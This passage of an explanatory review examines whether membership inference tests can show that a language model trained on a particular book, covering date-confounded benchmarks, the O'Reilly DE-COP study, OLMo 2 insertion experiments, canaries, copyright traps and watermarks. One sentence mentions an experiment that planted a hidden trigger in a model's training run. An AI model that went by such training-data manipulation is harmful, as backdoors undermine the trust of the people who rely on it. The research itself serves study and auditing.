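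Even if a blind classifier beats an attack on a benchmark, the attack was not necessarily detecting dates. The classifier learned from labelled examples and Min-K% did not, so the two may rely on different things. When Das and colleagues made sure that no author appeared in both the training and the test passages for their BookMIA classifier, its AUC fell to 0.803, below that of Min-K%. Min-K% may therefore have detected some real memorisation, which would be unsurprising for books that ChatGPT was known to recite. But the benchmark cannot show how much, and Duan and colleagues found that a change of dates alone can raise an AUC from about 0.52 to 0.72.

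Longer texts may help. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference attacks can work on language models, but only on many documents at once. Meeus and colleagues found that combining the scores within a single research paper barely beat guessing. A publisher testing its whole catalogue may therefore be better placed than an author testing one novel.

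### Substitutes for a model trained without the book

Even an attack that worked on a fair benchmark would not give the novelist the false positive rate that Zhang, Das and colleagues ask for. That rate can only be measured by repeatedly training the model without her book. Success on Pythia would show that the attack has a low false positive rate for Pythia and the Pile, but it would be little evidence about a commercial model trained on different data. Zhang, Das and colleagues examine three substitutes for the models trained without the book and reject all of them.

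The most common substitute is to run the test on texts written after the model's training data ended. BookMIA chose its non-members this way, and the method fails for the reasons Das and colleagues found. A judge who learns that the model fits a 2015 novel better than novels from 2024 cannot tell whether the difference comes from training on that novel or from the nine years between them.

The second substitute is to compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff. Meeus and colleagues proposed this design and tried it on OpenLLaMA, an open model whose data ended in February 2023. They used research papers from February as members and papers from March as non-members. The AUC of their word-count classifier fell to 0.534, so most of the difference between the groups had gone, and the attacks did little better than guessing. Das and colleagues still found some difference, with March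 papers about 25 times more likely to contain the term "GPT-4" or a formatting command for a conference with a March deadline.

Zhang and colleagues object that this design suits very few works. It can test only texts from a narrow window, and Meeus and colleagues themselves doubt that enough crime novels are published in any one month. The cutoff may not be firm, since OpenAI acknowledges that its training data can include some later material. The test would also be weak. If a company whose data ended in April 2023 had collected its novels in 2021, every novel from early 2023 would be a non-member, and the test would find nothing even if the company had used thousands of older ones. Recent books have also had little time to be copied across the web, and models memorise repeated text most.

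The third substitute is the author's own unpublished material. Pratyush Maini and colleagues suggested comparing a published text with earlier drafts that never left the author's computer. If the model fits the published version much better than the drafts, that would suggest it was trained on that version. The argument for this is sound. Suppose an author writes 1,000 equally good versions of a sentence and publishes one at random. If the choice had no influence on the model, the published version has a 1% chance of being among the ten versions to which the model assigns the highest probability, whatever the model. A test that flags the sentence when it ranks in the top ten therefore has a known FPR of 1%, without any retraining.

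Real drafts break both conditions. An author publishes the best version rather than a random one, and a model may assign higher probability to polished prose even if it was never trained on the book. More seriously, a published book, unlike its drafts, leaves traces across the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have written about Leo Osborne, whose first name and surname are about as common in Britain as Harry and Potter. If a company removed every extract of the books from its data and trained a model, the model would still assign the real text a higher probability than the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because the rest of the web is full of Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require a world in which everybody had written about Leo Osborne instead.

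Some authors who sued OpenAI offered ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could learn to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages. The objection is weaker for a novel that few web pages discuss, but a model will probably have memorised less of such a novel.

The ranking argument does work if the author hides a random string in a text before publishing it, because nobody will quote the string. This does not help with a book that is already published.

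A test with an unknown false positive rate (FPR) can still provide some evidence of membership, even if it cannot prove it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often the test flags members than non-members. On the random split, the reference-free scores flagged members and non-members at nearly the same rate, so a positive result from one of them is very weak evidence.

### Newer attacks, older non-members

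Researchers have continued to propose reference-free attacks, and the most useful thing to check about each is how they chose the non-members. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only a model's written output. The attack gives the model the first half of a passage, collects up to 100 continuations, and measures how much of the real second half appears in each as matching runs of words. The passage's score is the highest of these measurements.

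Versions of this attack reached AUCs of 0.83 to 0.93 on BookMIA against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, but 0.49 to 0.54 on the Pile's random split against the Pythia models. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge the date problem and explain that few other benchmarks are available for closed models.

Hallinan and colleagues also built a harder benchmark from pairs of versions of the same Wikipedia article, so that the topics match. The member is the version from the end of 2016, and the non-member is a heavily edited version from 2024 or later. Against GPT-4, the attack's AUC was 0.84 on a date-split benchmark of Wikipedia articles and 0.57 on this one. Some of that drop may be due to text that the two versions share, which makes the non-members partly members. They conclude that newer models such as GPT-4o resist these attacks better, but that depends on the benchmark. The attack's AUC against GPT-4o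 was slightly lower than against the GPT-3.5 models on the harder benchmark, at 0.55, but well above theirs on the date-split one, at 0.83.

The attack is more useful to an author in individual cases than you would expect from its AUC. If one of the continuations reproduced fifty words of the kitchen paragraph, that would be extraction, which Zhang and colleagues accept as evidence.

*Gap-K%* (2026), which scores a text by the gap between the model's top prediction and the actual next token, has been tested on both WikiMIA and a random split of the Pile. Only the Pile test can show whether it detects training. *AttenMIA* (2026) looks for traces of training in a model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. Companies don't release these weights for closed models, so an author could use such an attack only on an open one. As with the other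 attacks, a high AUC on a date-split benchmark would not show that it detects training.

### O'Reilly's paywalled books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) is the best-known study to apply these methods to one publisher's books. The researchers tested OpenAI's models on 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, which puts part of each book online for free and the rest behind a paywall. OpenAI had no licence for the books. Tim O'Reilly, a co-author, is the publisher's chief executive, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work.

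They used a quiz called DE-COP, which André Duarte and colleagues had devised the year before. Another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes three paraphrases of a paragraph, and the model under test has to pick the original from the four versions. The quiz repeats each question with the versions in all 24 possible orders, because models tend to favour certain positions. A book's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over all its paragraphs. The AUC measures how well this score separates books published before the model's cutoff from those published after it.

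Asking a model to pick the original passage from among paraphrases is a better test than comparing raw losses, because the paraphrases have the same subject and date as the original. The test still needs a baseline from books published after the model's cutoff. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but on these books GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 31% of the time, GPT-4o mini 57% and GPT-4o 78%. Better models are better at recognising human prose, so if GPT-4o picks out an author's paragraphs 80% of the time, that is almost no evidence that it was trained on her book.

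On paywalled text, GPT-4o reached an AUC of 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.96. GPT-4o mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.54, both close to guessing. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have the same cutoff date, so Rosenblat and colleagues argue that a mere difference between older and newer books should have raised both scores. That is reasonable but not decisive, because the smaller model may be worse at distinguishing older books from newer ones.

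The researchers also shuffled the labels "before" and "after" among the books at random, and only 1.4% of the shuffles produced an AUC as high as GPT-4o's. They also tried false cutoff dates. Earlier dates separated the books less well than the real one, but some later dates separated them better. This led the researchers to discover that two of their supposedly unseen books had been partly available before the cutoff as early-release drafts. If OpenAI trained on those drafts, the reported AUC is too low.

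The claim about the paywall is weaker. GPT-4o seemed to recognise the paywalled text better, since its AUC on the free text was only 0.64. That advantage disappeared when the researchers compared the last free passage in each chapter with the first paywalled passage after it (0.80 for free, 0.74 for paywalled), and they now treat the gap as descriptive. All the books were also in LibGen, the pirate library, and passages may have reached the training data through quotations or users pasting text into ChatGPT.

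The main weakness is the small number of books. GPT-4o's AUC of 0.82 comes from 19 books from before the cutoff and five from after it, and means that the older book scored higher in about 78 of the 95 pairs. This is moderate evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on some of the 19, but the AUC doesn't show which ones. Suppose one of the 19 scored higher than all five later books. If it were no different from those five, it would still rank first one time in six, so the FPR for a claim that GPT-4o was trained on it is about 17%. Without the two later books that had early releases, the FPR is 25%.

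## OLMo 2 1B: one training run repeated with chosen documents swapped in

Anyone with enough processors can repeat the training of OLMo 2, unlike that of GPT-4o, because the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research organisation, released the data, code and settings along with the weights. Banaei and colleagues used these to come closer than anyone else to the exact comparison on a real developer's training recipe. Their two models' training data differed only in documents they had chosen, yet they could still seldom tell whether a model had trained on a particular document.

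### Running one stage again

AI2 trained OLMo 2 1B, the smallest model in the family, on 4 trillion tokens and then, in a stage called *mid-training*, on another 50 billion from a more selective collection. Anyone with the random seed can reconstruct the sequence of 12.2 million chunks in mid-training, each 4,096 tokens long.

The team lacked the resources to repeat the first stage, so they started from the checkpoint AI2 had saved at the end of it. From there they trained on the same chunks in the same order as AI2, except that they replaced 24,081 chunks (0.2%) with documents of their own. AI2's released model had continued from the same checkpoint with the original chunks, so it served as the counterfactual model for all the inserted documents together. Adding a document to a run that lacked it measures the same thing as removing it from a run that had it, and adding documents let the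 team choose them at random.

Most of the candidates were research papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages, and question-and-answer posts from Stack Exchange. Banaei and colleagues sorted them by source, length and how well the starting checkpoint predicted them, then paired neighbours in the sorted list to make 7,814 pairs. For each pair, they flipped a coin to decide which document to insert into training and which to leave out as its *held-out partner*.

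The main results come from 4,832 of these pairs, in which the inserted document appeared only once and neither document was already in AI2's data. To check for existing copies, the team searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for shared passages of 40 words or more and threw out 156 candidates.

They measured the effect of training on a document as

effect = average over pairs of [gain of the inserted document − gain of its partner]

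where each gain compares their model with AI2's. Subtracting the partner's gain removes, on average, anything that raised both.

### What a single exposure leaves behind

Training on a document once raised its log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The average effect was 40 standard deviations from what the coin flips alone would produce if training had no effect.

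It is hard to tell from the trace whether a single document was in the training data. With the gain as the score, the AUC was 0.767, but the test identified only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. At an FPR of 0.1% it identified 0.19%, which is hardly better than guessing.

Banaei and colleagues found two ways to improve on this. One is to divide the gain by its estimated standard error, so a steady gain over many tokens counts for more than an erratic one. The other is to set a separate threshold for each source, which requires knowing where a document came from and having similar documents that the model certainly never trained on.

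| Score | Members caught, one threshold for all | Members caught, one threshold per source |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Standardised gain | 8.8% | 31.4% |

All four figures are for an FPR of 1%. Most of the benefit of separate thresholds came from Stack Exchange posts. With the plain gain, the test detected 52% of these posts and 5.5% of full arXiv papers, although training had raised the log-probability of both by nearly the same amount (0.0251 and 0.0232 nats per token). The posts are short and often formulaic, and their gains varied much less than those of the papers, so a small shift was easier to detect.

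A positive result is also less likely to be correct when members are rare. If 5% of the documents under test are members, only 17% of those flagged by the plain gain at an FPR of 1% are members. If 0.2% are members, about the share of chunks that the team replaced, fewer than 1% of the flagged documents are. An author with independent reasons to suspect a company can therefore trust a positive result more than somebody who tests a whole library.

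### Gains on documents that nobody inserted

Training on the document produced a gain of 0.0221 nats per token, or about 90 nats over 4,096 tokens. This made that stretch of text roughly 10³⁹ times more probable. The novelist's kitchen paragraph became 10⁵⁴ times more probable, which seemed to rule out coincidence. But with ratios of this size, the test missed 96% of the documents that were in the training data.

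This is because documents outside the training data also gained. The held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token on average, almost twice the effect of inserting a paper. A separate group of arXiv papers that were never in any pair gained 0.0440. Banaei and colleagues call this *domain spillover*. About 3,000 arXiv papers made up 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens, and training on them probably made the model better at predicting research papers in general.

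For a stretch of 4,096 tokens, the averages work out as follows.

| arXiv papers | Gain per token | Gain over 4,096 tokens | Times more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out papers | 0.042 nats | 172 nats | 10⁷⁵ |
| Extra gain from inserting the paper | 0.023 nats | 95 nats | 10⁴¹ |
| Inserted papers, total | 0.065 nats | 267 nats | 10¹¹⁶ |

Suppose a researcher whose paper was held out found that the new model made it 10⁷⁵ times more probable than AI2's model did. If the text had been sampled from one of the two models, this ratio would leave no doubt about which one. But to decide whether the new model trained on her paper, she needs to know how often a paper it had not trained on would gain 172 nats, which is a ratio of about 10⁷⁵. In this experiment, held-out arXiv papers gained 172 nats on average.

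Subtracting the average spillover does not settle individual cases either, because the spillover varied between documents. Across all pairs, the difference between an inserted document and its partner had a standard deviation of 0.0309 nats per token, or 127 nats over 4,096 tokens, which is larger than the average effect of 90 nats. A paper that gained 220 nats might be an inserted paper on which training had little effect, or a held-out paper that resembled many of the inserted ones.

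Testing more of the text helped little beyond the first 4,096 tokens. Among papers at least that long, the AUC was 0.587 using the first 16 tokens and 0.726 using the first 4,096, and the rest of the paper added 0.003. Chance variation between tokens averages out over a long text, but a general improvement in predicting, say, papers on graph theory raises the probabilities of tokens throughout such a paper.

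The objection does not apply to the kitchen paragraph, which gained 125 nats over only 50 tokens. Spillover at the arXiv rate would account for about 2 of those nats. A similar total gain over 4,096 tokens would be unremarkable. Anyone presenting such a ratio in court should therefore also give the number of tokens and the gains of comparable texts that the model never trained on.

Some of the spillover may come from differences in training setup rather than from the inserted documents. Banaei and colleagues trained on 16 processors, while AI2 used 256 and slightly different software. Banaei and colleagues cannot fully separate the effects of these differences from those of the insertions. They think the data are the more likely cause, because the largest shift was in the source that received the most insertions. Among the smaller sources, though, the size of the shift did not follow the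 number of inserted tokens.

Two other experiments make it plausible that the data were responsible. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments inside one training run of an OLMo 2 model, ranging from planting fictional facts to planting a hidden trigger, and found no sign that the experiments affected one another. But they found that related material did interact. When they trained a checkpoint on the answers to an easy set of science questions, its accuracy on a harder set rose by 6.2 percentage points.

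Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, replaced far less text. They trained 32 models of 124 million parameters from scratch, four for each of eight seeds. They left one run per seed unaltered, and in each of the other three they replaced a single training sequence with one containing a 194-token passage. At the end of training, the largest difference between an altered run and the unaltered run with the same seed was 0.0522 nats per token, on a passage that the altered model had never trained on. They attribute this difference to drift that the altered runs shared, so even a comparison that changes one sequence needs a control text.

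Near access-freeness has the same difficulty. If AI2's model served as the safe model, the new model would fail a limit of k = 200 on a paper it never trained on, because its gain of 172 nats is 249 bits. When a safe model's training data lacks a work's whole genre, almost any other model will appear to have copied the work.

### Claims about a collection

Much of the variation between documents cancels when a test combines several of them. Suppose a claimant has n pairs, each with one suspected document and one matched document that is certainly not in the training data, and tests whether the suspected documents gained more on average. The number of pairs she needs is roughly

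n ≈ [(1.64 + 0.84) / d]²

where d is the average effect divided by its standard deviation, 1.64 sets the risk of a false accusation at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting real use. In this experiment d was 0.71, so n comes to 12.2, and 13 pairs are enough. With the standardised gain, seven are enough. For a false-accusation risk of 1%, the same formula with 2.33 in place of 1.64 gives about 20 pairs.

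Banaei and colleagues also compared unpaired groups of documents. The average gain of 20 inserted documents exceeded that of 20 held-out documents about 99% of the time.

An author with one novel could not get the same benefit by cutting it into 13 chapters, because whatever raised the probability of one chapter would probably have raised the others too.

Even a publisher with a large catalogue would need well-matched controls, because adding documents strengthens bias as much as evidence. When the team compared 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which it had inserted, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A publisher that compared its crime novels with cookbooks could make the same mistake with high confidence.

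### How close the second model has to be

No claimant will have the exact counterfactual model. AI2 had also trained OLMo 2 1B through mid-training with other seeds, so the team could use a model trained on the same collection in a different order as a more realistic substitute. The team also tried the checkpoint from before mid-training, which anyone can download.

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% FPR | Pairs needed for a collection |
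|---|---|---|---|
| Same seed (the counterfactual) | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Different seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |

The model with a different seed kept 92% of the counterfactual's advantage over guessing. On text that neither had trained on, two AI2 runs with different seeds differed by 0.0001 nats per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. This variation between seeds accounts for only about 12% of the variance in the differences between partners.

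This seems to answer the worry that the seed alone could produce a gain of a few hundredths of a nat, but only for the end of training. All these runs started from the same checkpoint, so the seed affected only the order of the last 1.2% of the tokens. Hayes and colleagues retrained a model from scratch with the data in different orders and found that the verdicts on 18% of members were no better than coin flips. Two complete training runs of a large model would probably differ by much more than AI2's runs did.

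The outsider's reference model trained on exactly the same collection as the target, which is an unusual advantage. The 92% is therefore an upper limit on what someone could achieve by following a published recipe.

Scores that didn't use a reference model picked up little of the signal, with AUCs between 0.517 and 0.566, including 0.527 for Min-K%. Banaei and colleagues think these scores mostly measure how hard a text is to predict, and they had matched the texts in each pair on that difficulty.

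Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat higher figures in *OLMo-Detect*. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality, but not on how well a model predicted them. They then ran 15 reference-free attacks on four OLMo 2 models. The average AUC rose from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.61 for the largest, with 32 billion parameters. The best attack, compression-calibrated loss, averaged 0.68. Sets of mathematics problems raised these averages a great deal. The stronger attacks had an AUC of 0.86 on the problem sets and 0.59 on everything else, including ordinary web pages and research papers.

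Altered versions of a book's sentences are a poor substitute for a model trained without the book. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested this approach with sentences from six classic novels, changing one word in each to a near-synonym. The models gave the author's original a higher probability more than 90% of the time, by about 0.4 nats per token, which is 18 times the effect of one exposure in the OLMo 2 experiment. The margin was about the same whether the original sentence appeared in the training data once or a hundred times, so it mostly reflected how well the author had chosen the word.

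### Repetition and forgetting

Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times, and the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies | Effect per token | Members caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 nats | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 nats | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 nats | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 nats | 79% |

The test therefore began to detect most members somewhere between four and eight copies. Each row from two copies upwards uses only about 100 pairs, so one or two held-out papers set the threshold, and the percentages are rough. At 32 copies the effect was 0.73 nats per token. If it kept growing linearly, an average paper would need about 110 copies to gain as much per token as the kitchen paragraph did in the invented example.

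The timing of an exposure made almost no difference to the final effect, but only because early documents had larger peak effects that happened to be offset by more fading. The team scored every document at 24 checkpoints during the stage. A document's effect jumped when the model trained on it, then faded as training continued. Documents from the first 4,000 updates (out of nearly 24,000) had an average peak effect of 0.084 nats per token and kept 21% of it to the end. Documents from after update 20,000 peaked at 0.022 and kept 82%, so both groups finished at about 0.018.

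The peaks shrank because AI2 steadily lowered the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, to zero during the stage. Early documents caused larger adjustments, but their effects had longer to fade. A different schedule would change the balance between these two effects. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* found a strong bias towards recent data in OLMo 2 13B, a larger model in the same family.

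The trace of a document can also disappear during later training. Speck and Shepard inserted their passages near the start of training. Fifty updates later, models that had trained on a passage predicted it better than models that had not, by about 0.04 nats per token, in all eight seeds. After the remaining 9,300 updates, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. For one of the two prose passages, the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the original effect had it lasted.

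The OLMo 2 experiment inserted all of its documents in the last 1.2% of training, where they were more likely to be memorised. A book used once, early in the 4 trillion tokens before that, would probably be memorised less than any of the figures above suggest.

### After the model becomes an assistant

Before releasing a model, companies usually follow this kind of training with *post-training*, which teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Banaei and colleagues applied AI2's full post-training recipe to both models, with the same data and seeds, to see whether it would remove the evidence.

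Most of the average effect remained after post-training. It fell to 70% of its original size after training on example conversations, then rose to 90% after training on pairs of answers, one marked as better. It was 89% in the assistant AI2 released, which had also been through reinforcement learning on mathematics and instruction-following. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697 because the gains varied more between documents. The largest drop was on Stack Exchange posts, the easiest cases, where the AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745.

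Post-training also changed which documents provided the strongest evidence. The effects measured on individual pairs before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32. A document that stood out in the original model might not stand out in the released one, so a claimant would do better to test the original if a court could order the company to hand it over. To test the released assistant, she would also need a reference model that had gone through the same post-training, since that is how the team obtained these figures.

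### What might be different for a book

The team studied one small model at one late stage of training, and none of the inserted documents was a book, so any conclusions about novels are inferences. They also inserted all the documents together, so their estimate is the average effect of training on a document when thousands of others were inserted with it.

The number of copies is probably the most important difference. Pirated copies of a popular novel circulate widely, and a collection might easily contain more than eight. Inexact copies also add to memorisation. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) inserted 100-token sequences into further training of four finished models and compared exact copies with altered ones. In two of those models, a copy with 10% of its tokens replaced added 60 to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. With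 half the tokens replaced, a copy added 13 to 19% as much. A scan full of errors, or a review that quotes a page with small mistakes, would therefore add to the model's memory of the novel.

Results on real novels are less encouraging than the table of copies suggests. Nik Khah counted how often sentences from the middle of the six classic novels appeared in the main OLMo 2 training data, and typically found tens of copies. A test based on OLMo 2 1B's loss separated these sentences from altered ones with an AUC of about 0.60, and did no better for sentences with hundreds of copies than for those with fewer than ten. The test reached an AUC of 0.83 only on famous lines, which other writers quote widely and which had a median of about 1,200 copies.

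He then compared OLMo 2 with Pythia. Their training data contained different numbers of copies of the same sentences, so if copies mattered, each family should have been better at predicting the sentences it had trained on more often. For the models with about 7 billion parameters, differences in the number of copies accounted for less than 1% of the variation within a book.

The two sets of results are compatible. Nik Khah tested single sentences of 10 to 16 words, with copies spread over the main stage of training, and had no matched model trained without them. Banaei and colleagues tested whole papers that the model had trained on recently. A novelist could test a whole book, but the model would have seen it during the main stage of training, which makes detection harder. Nobody has measured this case with a matched second model.

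Some books are also far more famous than others. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that Meta's Llama 2 models had memorised much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, which the smaller models had barely memorised. The largest model had memorised more of both books than the smaller ones. Bordt and Pawelczyk likewise found that the effects of inserted text generally grew with model size, so a model much larger than OLMo 2 1B might show a stronger trace of a book.

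A novel's length could increase its gain from being in the training data, or make little difference. A 130,000-token novel fills about 32 chunks, and OLMo 2's training software shuffles chunks, so the model would train on different chapters at scattered points. Chapters share characters, places and style, so training on one should make the others more predictable. This spillover within the book would be a real form of dependence on it. However, the arXiv papers gave almost no further evidence after 4,096 tokens. If a novel's gain depends mainly on how much the rest of the collection resembles it, the next 126,000 tokens may not help much.

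The measured effect also depends on which version of the text is tested. For one group of arXiv papers, the team inserted text from the source files into the training data, then scored both that text and the text extracted from the papers' PDFs. The effect on the PDF text was about 35% of the effect on the source text, though the estimate is uncertain (between 10% and 53%). An author who tests a model with her clean manuscript could similarly miss much of the evidence if the model trained on a bad scan.

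The hardest part of running this test on a book is finding its partner. For a paper on graph theory, there is usually another of similar length and difficulty that the developer didn't use. For a famous novel, the partner would have to be an equally famous novel missing from every pirate library. An obscure novel would be easier to match, but it would probably leave a fainter trace in the model. Selection is also different, because in the experiment a coin flip decided which document of each pair the model trained on, whereas the books in a company's collection are there because somebody chose to copy them.

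## Passages planted at random: copyright traps and the Hubble models

In the OLMo 2 experiment, a coin flip decided which document of each pair went into the training data, so only chance or the training could explain a difference between the two groups. An author can't control what a company trains on, but she can choose at random which passages to plant in her text before she publishes it.

### One model and 999 unused sentences

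Suppose the novelist writes 1,000 nonsense sentences, draws one at random and hides it in the web page that carries her first chapter. She keeps the other 999 private. Later she ranks all 1,000 by their likelihood under the company's model. If the company never used the page, its model cannot depend on her draw, so the planted sentence is equally likely to take any rank and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first.

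The unused sentences take the place of the model trained without the book. They show how the company's own model scores similar text it never trained on. Because the planted sentence was drawn at random, it had no advantage over them to begin with.

The *p-value* of a result is the chance of getting one at least as extreme if the company had not used the page. A planted passage that ranks r-th among N candidates has

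p = r / N

Zhang and colleagues argued that ordinary membership tests cannot prove anything about a commercial model, but they proved that this test can. In any finished model, whatever its data or random seed, at most k of the N candidate passages can rank in the top k (counting ties against the author), so a passage drawn at random has at most a k/N chance of ranking there.

The test relies on the author's random choice of which sentence to plant, not on randomness in training, so nobody needs to know how the company trained its model or to train another. Ranking a finished model against retrained ones took 99 extra training runs, at about $17 billion, to certify a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. With a planted sentence, the same certification needs only 99 unused sentences, which cost almost nothing to score.

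The proof needs a truly random draw and a sentence that nobody will quote, so the novelist hides a meaningless one. In court, she would also have to show that she had not picked the sentence after seeing the scores, perhaps by depositing the list and the draw with a third party before publication. If she tested 50 companies' models, the chance that at least one would rank the sentence first by luck would be up to 5%.

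### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, devised this kind of test to help developers check whether a model trained on private messages might reveal somebody's credit card number. They added random sequences, which they called *canaries*, to the training data and compared them with equivalent sequences that they had left out. In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. Of all the nine-digit numbers that could have ended the sentence, the model gave the inserted one the highest probability. The next most likely number differed from it by one digit and was about 15 times less likely.

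Their measure, *exposure*, is

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

which is the p-value on a logarithmic scale, since it equals −log₂ p. Ranking first among 1,000 candidates gives an exposure of about 10 bits, and ranking first among a billion gives about 30.

Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, worked out what to expect from a model that has memorised nothing. The median exposure is then 1 bit and the average about 1.44, so a value of 1 or 2 is no evidence of anything. He also connected exposure to ε. Plant many canaries, and call a sequence a member if it scores better than the median canary. Half the canaries pass, so the true-positive rate is 50%. If the median exposure is E, a share 2⁻ᴱ of the unused sequences pass, which is the FPR. Differential privacy (with δ = 0) limits the ratio of these two rates to e^ε, so

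ε ≥ ln 2 × (E − 1)

If the median exposure were 10 bits, ε would be at least 6.2. If each canary appeared eight times in the training data, the bound for a single appearance would be an eighth of that, 0.78. One training run is enough for this estimate because the many random insertions take the place of repeated runs, but a proper audit has to correct for sampling error and for canaries that influence one another.

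Planted passages do influence one another. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) gave finished models further training on emails containing four-digit codes. Codes that appeared twice had an exposure well above the baseline when other codes in the same data appeared up to 64 times. When every code appeared exactly twice, exposure fell to the baseline. If a code was already visible in the model's input, the model learned to copy it from there and hardly memorised it, even after many repetitions.

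### Traps in 6,000 books

Mapmakers have long added streets that don't exist so they can tell when a rival has copied their map. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same thing with books. They worked with the developers of CroissantLLM, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and computer code.

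To test copyright traps, researchers took public-domain books from Project Gutenberg that were not otherwise in the training data. For each of 6,000 books, they used Meta's Llama 2 7B to generate a passage of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, and inserted it at between one and 1,000 random places in the book. The model was then trained on each book twice. They also left 500 books unaltered to see whether existing methods could recognise them as training data. Two methods reached AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524, so they could barely detect the books without traps.

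To detect a trap, the team divided CroissantLLM's loss on it by Llama 2 7B's loss. The non-members were passages that Llama 2 7B generated in the same way but they never inserted.

| Copies in the book | 25-token trap | 50-token trap | 100-token trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

Even the best AUC, 0.748, is weak evidence for one book. An unused trap would look more memorised than the planted one about a quarter of the time, so the average p-value would be about 0.25. Planting 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap would also add 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average book in the experiment, so about half of the text a reader bought would be the trap.

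Traps that were less predictable to Llama 2 7B worked better. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

The 1,000 copies left surprisingly little trace, given that Banaei and colleagues could detect most research papers after four to eight. One likely reason is that those papers were much longer than the traps and were added at the very end of training. Another is that all the copies of a trap were in the same book. CroissantLLM trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens, and with 1,000 copies each stretch held about ten. The model could predict the later ones by repeating the first, as it could with Schwarzschild and colleagues' visible codes, so predicting them depended less on storing the trap in the weights.

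Meeus and colleagues reported AUCs rather than p-values, and Zhang and colleagues criticised the traps for lacking a proper hypothesis test, as did the next study. An author can easily fix this by generating 1,000 traps in the same way, publishing one at random, and ranking it against the rest.

### Watermarks across a collection

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes a method based on a random draw. The owner of a collection, such as a news archive, generates a mark from a secret random seed and adds it to many documents before publishing them. To test a model, the owner compares its loss on that mark with its loss on marks generated from other seeds.

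The experiments used two kinds of mark. One is a string of random characters at the end of each document. The other replaces some letters with characters from other alphabets that look identical on screen but give the model different tokens. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, the random strings became easier to detect as more documents carried them, up to about 200 documents. Longer strings were also easier to detect, because averaging over more tokens makes the scores of the unused strings vary less. When several owners used the lookalike letters independently, the model learned many of the odd spellings, and each owner's mark became harder to detect.

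More training data weakened the marks in a model with 70 million parameters, but hardly affected them in one with 410 million. Wei and colleagues also tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, using *hashes* that were already in its training data instead of planted marks. Hashes are long, random-looking codes that programs use as fingerprints for files. Those that appeared at least 90 times were reliably detectable at an FPR of 5%. One of the longest kind stood out very strongly after only 12 appearances. Two others of that kind appeared often but were barely detectable, and nearly all their appearances were in a single document. A mark therefore works much better when it appears on a hundred web pages than when it appears a hundred times in one novel.

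### Hubble: book passages with a known number of copies

Instead of nonsense strings, Wei later led a team that used real text, including passages from books, and inserted it at random into the training data of models trained from scratch. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each size on both 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. They trained every version twice, once with the inserted passages and once without.

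The book passages were 1,000 characters long and came from Project Gutenberg. The team randomly assigned each one to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed web documents that overlapped with any inserted text, so these counts should be close to exact. The insertions, which also included biographies and exam questions, made up 0.08% of the smaller collection and 0.016% of the larger.

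The table gives the AUC of the plain loss test on passages from little-read books, for models trained on 500 billion tokens. The non-members are the passages that the team assigned zero copies.

| Copies | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters, nothing inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.495 |
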